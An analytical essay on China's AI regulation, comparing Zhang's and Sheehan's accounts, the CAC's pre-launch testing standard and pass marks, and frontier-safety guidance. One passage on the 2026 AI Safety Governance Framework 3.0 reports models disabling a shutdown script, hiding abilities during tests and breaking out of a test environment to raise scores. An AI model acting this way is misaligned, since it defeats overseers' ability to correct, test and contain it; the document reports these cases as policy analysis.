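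Zhang thinks this function is especially important in China. Where a law is vague, officials and judges follow current policy, so companies read each new law for signs of what that policy is. A law is also a more credible sign than a speech, because rival ministries had to agree on it. For example, Chinese internet companies had long raised foreign money through offshore holding companies, a structure of doubtful legality. A 2015 draft law would have restricted the practice, but the final 2019 law left the restriction out, and many investors took the omission as a sign that the government would tolerate it.

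She reads the Interim Measures the same way. The CAC had softened its draft and six other bodies had signed the final text, so investors and officials could infer that supporters of growth had won the argument. The text also encourages ministries, companies and universities to work together on training data, computing power and international standards. By late August 2023 Beijing had released 59 training datasets from 26 organisations. In 2024 at least 17 city governments reportedly promised vouchers to help AI start-ups pay for computing.

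Zhang's claim that the Interim Measures act as a signal is more plausible than the claim that they aid coordination. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed laws to promote AI in 2022, and Beijing announced its measures on training data in May 2023, two months before the CAC issued the Interim Measures. Much of this local activity would probably have happened without them. Zhang also grants that an "interim" rule gives only weak assurance about long-term policy.

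Her next premise is that the rules do very little to protect the public. For instance, the Interim Measures forbid companies to infringe intellectual property when they train a model, but don't define infringement. According to Zhang, by early 2024 nobody had used the AI rules to hold a Chinese AI company accountable for infringing people's rights. The premise fits the Interim Measures better than the earlier rule on recommendation algorithms, which gave users a working off switch.

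Zhang concludes that leniency gives Chinese companies a short-term advantage over European companies, which face more regulation, and American ones, which face copyright lawsuits. But it also lets dangers grow. The security assessment concentrates on content, and the Interim Measures exempt research and AI for businesses. If officials are slow to report a new kind of harm, China's leaders may not react until it is very hard to reverse. She told Hendrix that she expected AI regulation to stay very lax "until something really bad happened".

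### The four eras of Singer and Sheehan

Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, explain similar swings by Beijing's confidence. When the leaders think China is technologically weak, they use technology to promote growth and loosen control. When they feel strong, they tighten it. The paper divides AI policy since 2017 into four eras:

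| Era | Chinese AI as Beijing saw it | Economy | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Go, 2017 to early 2020 | Still catching up | Growth of about 6.5 percent a year | Minimal |
| Crackdown, 2020 to late 2022 | Largely level with the US | Growth of 8.4 percent in 2021 | Tech crackdown; first two AI regulations |
| Catch-Up, late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1 percent in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3 percent in June 2023 | Softer Interim Measures; national AI law delayed |
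| Crossroads, from early 2025 | At the frontier after DeepSeek-R1 | Weak, with venture funding for AI start-ups down by almost half in a year | Undecided in July 2025 |

Regulation was minimal in the Go-Go Era even though the economy grew quickly, so technological confidence must be the main factor in this model. The table also contains only one completed tightening, which is little evidence of a cycle. The fall in venture funding is also a problem for Zhang, who thought the Interim Measures would reassure investors, but slow growth and geopolitics may explain it.

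Zhang, like Singer and Sheehan in their four eras, thinks the party wants growth as well as control, and attributes the softer rules of 2023 to a weak economy and American competition. They differ on what starts a tightening. Zhang thinks it is a problem that has become too big to ignore, while Singer and Sheehan think it is confidence. If a Chinese AI system caused a serious accident during a recession, Zhang would expect a crackdown. The four eras suggest restraint, although Singer and Sheehan add that worries about domestic stability could change the balance. In a boom without accidents, Zhang would expect the leniency to continue, and Singer and Sheehan would expect more control.

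### Rules and enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Singer and Sheehan made no firm forecast in July 2025, because Chinese AI looked strong while the economy looked weak, but they saw early signs of tightening. The CAC had adopted its labelling rule in March. In moves not covered by any of the CAC's AI rules, officials in Zhejiang province were reportedly screening DeepSeek's investors, and some of the company's employees had reportedly handed in their passports.

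Control has since tightened, at least in some areas. The CAC issued the companion rule in April 2026 and ran a national campaign against the misuse of AI. According to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), by early September the authorities had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content, acted against over 49,000 accounts and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps. The campaign targeted AI-made false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation of real people and content that harms minors.

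These are the CAC's own figures, and most of them count posts and accounts. The large AI companies appear in the announcement mainly as firms that had improved their filters and labels. But the CAC also sanctioned two ByteDance products, Jianying and Jimeng AI, for labelling violations, according to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026). *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) notes that the enforcement cases the CAC published on 15 September also covered AI labelling and services that resell access to large models.

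The CAC added rules and stepped up enforcement without an obvious AI disaster to prompt it, which does not fit Zhang's forecast well. The economy had not recovered its old strength either, with growth at 4.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). Technological confidence fits best among the explanations in the two models.

But this tightening is much milder than the one in 2020. The government has not treated any AI company as it treated Ant or Alibaba, and the CAC loosened several duties in the companion rule before issuing it. The CAC has also been approving new AI services faster than ever. Because it has tightened some requirements while making others easier to meet, Sheehan's description of narrow rules that officials keep extending and correcting fits better than a swing between leniency and strictness.

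Zhang's premise about weak public protection also needs updating. *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that on 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on civil liability for deepfakes, voice cloning and false statements by AI. The guidance applies existing laws, such as the Civil Code, and so fills some of the gaps in the CAC's rules. How much it helps victims will depend on the judges. Zhang studied more than a thousand judgments for *High Wire*, and Yan reports her view that Chinese courts seem to favour large platforms.

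### "Lenient" and "most burdensome"

Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, seems to contradict Zhang outright. He writes that China has had the world's "most extensive and burdensome AI regulations" for four years and largely caught up with the United States in that time. He was replying to American opponents of regulation, who argue that new rules would let China take the lead.

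Zhang and Sheehan are mostly measuring different things. Sheehan is thinking of what a company has to do before launch: vet its training data and put thousands of sensitive questions to the model. Most of this is about political content, and Zhang agrees that China controls it strictly. She calls the Chinese approach "bifurcated", because the authorities control information tightly but go easy on companies over matters such as copyright and privacy. (She isn't entirely consistent about this. In her conclusion, regulators in practice put development ahead of strict information control.)

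Zhang and Sheehan also make different comparisons. Writing in early 2024, Zhang expected the EU to enforce its AI Act rigorously, and she counted private lawsuits among the burdens on American companies. Sheehan, writing in 2026, ranks China's rules as the heaviest in the world, but he compares their burden only with that of American proposals. He mentions the EU's law only to contrast it with China's narrower rules. The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems, so it has been less strict than Zhang expected.

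Zhang and Sheehan differ less on enforcement than their wording suggests. Sheehan writes that Chinese regulators have learned a lot about the technology from years of meetings with companies, which has made enforcement "far more streamlined and reasonable".

Zhang and Sheehan disagree on whether the pre-launch procedure held companies back. Zhang thinks it did not significantly impede the major ones. On 31 August 2023, two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect, 11 companies including Baidu and SenseTime received approval. Sheehan says that some companies waited several months for an answer, and that others looked at the requirements and switched from generative AI to industrial applications. Both could be right if the best-known companies went first. Zhang cites Baidu's founder, Robin Li, who said in January 2024 that China had 238 large language models, of which only about 40 had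 approval, though some of the rest may never have been meant for the public.

Lawyers told Zhang in December 2023 that many companies no longer needed a licence and only had to register their security assessment with the local CAC office. Pi and colleagues, writing later, found that large models still went through rounds of testing. The CAC's current system may explain the difference, since a company that offers its own model must complete a full filing, while one that builds an app on another company's approved model only has to register the app locally.

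The number of full filings has risen quickly. According to Singer and Sheehan, companies filed 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, or about 20 a month in 2024. The total reached 988 by 30 June 2026, according to TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). By 31 October it was 1,245, with another 955 apps and functions registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). From July to October, the total rose by about 64 filings a month, more than three times the 2024 rate.

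So the procedure is not keeping most products off the market. It could still be demanding, because companies may have learned how to pass. Singer and Sheehan see the faster approvals as a sign that Beijing is more confident it can control what models say, which doesn't mean it cares less about what they say. The totals also leave out companies that failed, gave up or never applied.

Some of the early delays may have been due more to staffing than to strictness. Zhang writes in *High Wire* that the CAC has less capacity than older ministries. Yeo, reviewing the book for *Pacific Affairs*, finds this hard to reconcile with her description of the CAC as a powerful "supra-regulator". But an agency can be politically powerful and still have few people who know how to test a language model.

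### Catching up under regulation

China's experience is a good counterexample to the claim that a country which regulates AI will inevitably fall behind. But nobody knows how Chinese companies would have done without the rules, and they might have caught up sooner. The harm from the rules also includes the loss of companies that left generative AI, which a comparison of the best Chinese and American models doesn't measure.

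The timing is also a problem for Sheehan's argument. China caught up during what he and Singer call the Catch-Up Era, when Beijing had softened its rules to help companies, so Zhang could cite the same years as evidence that leniency works.

Sheehan concedes much of this. He says regulation did not cause China to catch up, and that policy matters far less than access to capital, research talent and computing power. China produces more top AI researchers than any other country, and companies such as Alibaba have the engineers and equipment to build large models. American companies have much more capital and computing power, which he thinks helped them regain part of their lead over the past year. If these factors matter so much, the size of the gap between the two countries is weak evidence about whether regulation helps or hurts.

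Zhang's expectations about competition have not held up well either. In June 2024 she told Hendrix that the tech crackdown had perhaps widened the gap with the United States, because it had shrunk China's big tech companies. Within a year DeepSeek, a start-up connected to a hedge fund, had a model at the frontier. Zhang also expected American caution about regulation to discourage China from regulating strictly. Yeo doubted this, given how closely Xi ties cybersecurity to national security. Events so far support Yeo's view, since China has kept adding binding rules even though the American testing programme of June 2026 is voluntary.

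Because the Interim Measures exempt research, a Chinese company could go on training better models while its chatbot waited for approval. China's record is therefore evidence about checks before a public launch, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if a government restricted model training.

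## Whether the rules serve censorship, safety or both

Chinese regulations require a chatbot to pass an *anquan* assessment before its public launch. *Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the same rule can sound to an English reader like a test for dangerous behaviour or a matter for the police, depending on the translation. Sheehan (2024) explains in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that Chinese discussions use the word for extreme risks from AI, the cybersecurity of models and control of politically sensitive content.

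Context sometimes makes the meaning of *anquan* clear. For years, party leaders have called for AI that is *anquan*, reliable and controllable, and Sheehan thinks they mostly had national security in mind. In July 2024, the party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for several years, called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. The document placed this call near passages on disasters, food and drug safety, and biosecurity, and covered AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan therefore thinks the call was about large-scale threats to public safety.

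The national standard for testing chatbots, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is harder to translate. Its own English title uses "security", but the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, mostly chose "safety" for its translation because it thinks the standard is mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse. However, the first risk the standard lists is incitement to subvert state power. Neither English word describes that risk well, and "safety" makes the standard look closer to Western work on AI safety than it is.

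Much of the disagreement about the CAC's rules confuses motive with effect. A rule is censorship-driven if officials wrote it, and chose which services it covers, in order to control what people read and say. It is safety-relevant if complying with it makes AI less likely to cause people serious harm, whatever officials intended. A rule can be both, since the methods a company uses to train a model to refuse calls for subversion can also train it to refuse instructions for a bomb. Frontier risk is narrower than safety in this sense. For example, a rule that protects children from a manipulative chatbot may do nothing about a model that helps someone build a weapon.

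### The case for censorship

Sheehan has done more than most analysts to draw attention to the rules' other aims, but he also ranks information control first. In 2023 he called it a central goal of all three of the CAC's early AI regulations. In 2026 he said the "primary goal" of the Interim Measures was to stop public models from producing content that breaks China's controls. He dates the government's wider interest in labelling, psychological harm and job losses to the past two years. This chronology is slightly oversimplified, since the 2022 regulation already protected delivery riders.

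The scope of the rules is strong evidence for his ranking. They single out services that could influence public opinion, and the testing standard is aimed mainly at the same group. The rules cover a weak public chatbot but not an extremely capable in-house model. Officials worried mainly about accidents would more naturally have started with a model's capabilities, or with uses such as medicine and power grids. The standard does include extra protections for such uses, but they apply only to providers whose services it already covers.

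The CAC's history as a content regulator is weaker evidence that its AI rules serve censorship. That history makes the agency likely to see a new technology as a content problem, but the agency has also issued rules with other purposes, such as the companion rule.

### How the pre-launch test works

The testing standard puts numbers on the government's priorities. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and grew out of a technical document of February 2024, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. It lists 31 types of risk in five groups. For each type, a company needs a minimum number of test questions, and for some types also a minimum number of keywords for finding prohibited content:

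| Group | Types | Examples | Questions per type | Keywords per type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 50 | 200 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 50 | 100 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 20 | No minimum |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, loss of privacy | 20 | No minimum |
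| Unsuitability for sensitive services | 2 | Badly wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 | No minimum |

The company needs at least 2,000 questions that could make the model produce such content, and must update them at least once a month. Testers pick at least 1,000 at random and judge the answers by hand. They also check the answers to at least 1,000 with software that looks for keywords or classifies the text. The pass mark is still 90 percent, as in the 2023 draft, and an answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks. Sheehan describes this as 90 percent "correct" answers, which is a little loose, because an evasive answer can also pass.

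The score is based on the model's own output, before any other processing, so a company can't pass just by putting a filter between the model and the user. It has to train the model to avoid the listed content.

A separate test covers refusals. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and at least 500 that it must answer, and testers try at least 300 of each. The questions it must answer include some on China's political system, history, beliefs and "heroic martyrs", and a chatbot that refused all political questions would do badly on these. Counting refusals would miss some censorship, because a model can answer a question about Chinese history but give only the officially approved version.

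The training data go through similar checks. If more than 5 percent of a source's content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company can't use that source. Testers then check at least 4,000 items of each kind of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must pass. Software also checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 percent of that sample must pass.

These numbers mostly support Sheehan's ranking. The test gives priority to political control, since the group that begins with subversion has the highest minimums and the required keywords cover only that group and discrimination. But the test also covers more than political control. The same group includes terrorism and the promotion of violence, which many democracies also restrict, and nine of the 31 types are forms of discrimination.

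The standard is formally a recommendation, but one of its stated purposes is to support the filing process, so a company that ignores it risks not getting its model approved. CSET is unsure how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, such as those on personal data and copyright, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### What a pass says about frontier risk

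A pass is decent evidence that a model rarely produces the listed content when someone asks for it in a fairly ordinary way. It also suggests that the company can change a model's behaviour through training and check the result. The standard has some requirements that any safety engineer would recognise, including searches for backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model) and a new assessment after each important update.

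But none of the 31 types is about help with weapons of mass destruction, AI-run cyberattacks or loss of human control. A tester might include a question about nerve agents under terrorism or harm to health. A refusal would show that the model's safeguards worked on that question, but not how much the model could help somebody who got around them, which is what tests for dangerous capabilities try to measure.

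The pass mark is also a poor fit for catastrophic risk. A model can give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That may be tolerable for a censor, who can have a remark deleted, but a single workable recipe for a biological weapon could be too many. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern one type of risk, a model could fail all 50 and still score about 97.5 percent overall. The test can also miss rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 questions, a test of 1,000 questions would have about a 90 percent chance of missing it.

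The test's timing is another limit, because a model could cause harm during research or in-house use without having undergone it. This adds to Angela Zhang's worry that China's leaders would react late to an accident.

### Growing concern about catastrophic risk

One reason to take Chinese safety concerns seriously is that prominent Chinese scientists share them. In 2021 Gao Wen, a computer scientist who has led a Politburo study session on AI, argued in a co-written paper that machines that improve themselves until they far surpass humans would be catastrophic without sufficient countermeasures. In 2023 Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in asking large tech companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Sheehan argues that such scientists matter more in China than they would in the United States, because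 academics fill the government's advisory bodies and company executives are less vocal.

Sheehan is cautious about how far these worries had reached the leadership by August 2024. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI in 2023, but the declaration created no new duties, and fear of exclusion from international rulemaking gave Beijing another reason to sign. The commentaries on the Third Plenum were also mixed. An official explainer mentioned jobs and privacy, while an article in the *People's Daily* called for research into "frontier safety technology".

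Sheehan suggested watching whether China would set up a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, which test advanced models. In February 2025, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to those institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Sheehan also thought regulators might turn Chinese laboratories' safety evaluations into requirements for developers, a much bigger step that researchers were still urging regulators to take in June 2026.

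James Zhang, Kodama and colleagues point out in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026) that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later, Xi called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. The researchers think the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes, which the paper defines as events that cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. But they conclude that China's existing measures mainly target harmful content and security problems.

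They propose requiring "frontier safety policies", in which a developer would announce in advance which dangerous capabilities it will test for, what results would count as too dangerous, and what safeguards it would add at each level. Laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models contain versions of this idea. China's emergency system already has prevention and monitoring phases, so the policies would fit into it fairly easily.

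James Zhang and colleagues also claim that the testing standard shows a willingness to impose "capability-based" requirements. This goes too far, because the 90 percent mark measures what a model's answers contain rather than what the model can do. The standard does show that Chinese regulators will set numerical pass marks and expect companies to meet them. That experience would be useful if the regulators ever wrote a capability test.

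### Guidance and plans

Most of what Chinese authorities have published on frontier risk isn't binding. The main document is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee also responsible for the testing standard, has issued in three versions. *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* appeared in September 2024 and proposed safety guidelines for developers, service providers and users. It already covered misuse for weapons and possible loss of human control. Version 2.0 followed a year later with principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The grade depends on where and how widely people use an AI system and how intelligent it is. The update also made preventing loss of control one of the framework's governing principles.

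TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI safety framework on 14 September 2026, under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives concrete examples of misbehaving models, citing reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, hid their abilities when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. The preface warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and that humans might fail to predict or control where this leads.

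Version 3.0 also uses the word *anquan* broadly. Its list of risks includes models that deceive their testers, training data that lead to illegal output, and foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips. An American reader would probably class these as issues of AI safety, censorship and trade policy, respectively. The framework also makes promoting AI innovation its "first priority", so it does not argue for slowing AI development.

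James Zhang and colleagues describe the framework as non-binding, and the form of the new version doesn't change that. A company that ignores its advice on loss of control breaks no rule. TC260's May 2026 guidelines on AI ethics and safety have a similar status, as a "principle-based and reference technical document", according to the World Internet Conference (2026). So do the September 2025 emergency guidelines, which sort AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, voluntarily pledged in December 2024 to test their models throughout the models' lives. The October 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law is binding but mentions AI risk monitoring and assessment only in general terms.

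Guidance can become more than advice in China. The testing standard began as a technical document and now supports the filing process. The government could add dangerous capabilities to the standard in the same way, but it left them out of the final text in April 2025, seven months after the first framework had named weapons and loss of control. This is some evidence that frontier risk was a lower priority than content, but officials may not have wanted to reopen a draft that had existed since May 2024.

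China's plans for AI safety are more ambitious. AI safety entered one of the country's Five-Year Plans for the first time in 2026, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter. These plans influence budgets and regulators' work for years. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official of the state planning agency, said that the government would create safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI, review its rules periodically, and get companies to disclose risks and report safety incidents and vulnerabilities, according to the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily (2026). At the same event, Wang said that several AI safety incidents had occurred around the world that year and called for joint work on standards and warnings, Sina Finance (2026) reported.

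Standards for the whole life cycle could fill the largest gap in the current rules, because they would apply to research and development as well as to public services. But Wang gave no date for them and did not list the dangers they would cover. They could be tests for deception and weapons knowledge, or they could extend the current checks on training data. The announcement is good evidence that the government wants broader rules, but it does not show that any company has to test for frontier risk yet.

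### Borrowing the tools without the aims

Sheehan thinks other governments can learn from China's regulatory tools even if they reject what China uses them for. He argued in 2023 that disclosure requirements, model audits and technical standards could serve authoritarian control of speech or democratic oversight of automated decisions. A contributor to ChinaFile's 2026 discussion agreed that China's experience may show which methods work, but traced the rules to control of the information environment.

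Testing before release is the best example for this view. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary programme for government tests of powerful new models 30 days before their release. The programme is meant to reduce cybersecurity risks and does not depend on Chinese-style control of speech. A government could also copy some details of China's procedure, such as random samples from a large set of questions, monthly updates and a check for needless refusals. It would only have to replace the 31 types of risk with its own.

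The rules' original purpose, censorship, limits their use as a template for AI safety, and the best example is their definition of a covered service. A government that copied it would collect a lot of information about chatbots but would miss an employer's hiring software and a laboratory's unreleased model. The required library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, helps officials who want a new slogan to disappear quickly, but it would do little against a model that plans a cyberattack in ordinary technical language. The standard also tells providers to set a limit on illegal or unhealthy prompts and suspend service to users who exceed it, which polices users rather than making the model safe.

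Sheehan has a good answer on the trigger for testing, since legislators who borrow the tests can write a different one. They could select models by their power, as the American programme does. The keyword library and the 90 percent mark are less suitable for borrowing because they were designed for regulating speech.

Local CAC offices' discretion over model filings is harder to remove. Any government with that power could use it to pressure developers over their models' output, even if the law mentioned only weapons or cyberattacks. Published pass marks and a right of appeal would reduce the danger, but they would also remove some of the flexibility that Sheehan sees as a strength of the Chinese approach.
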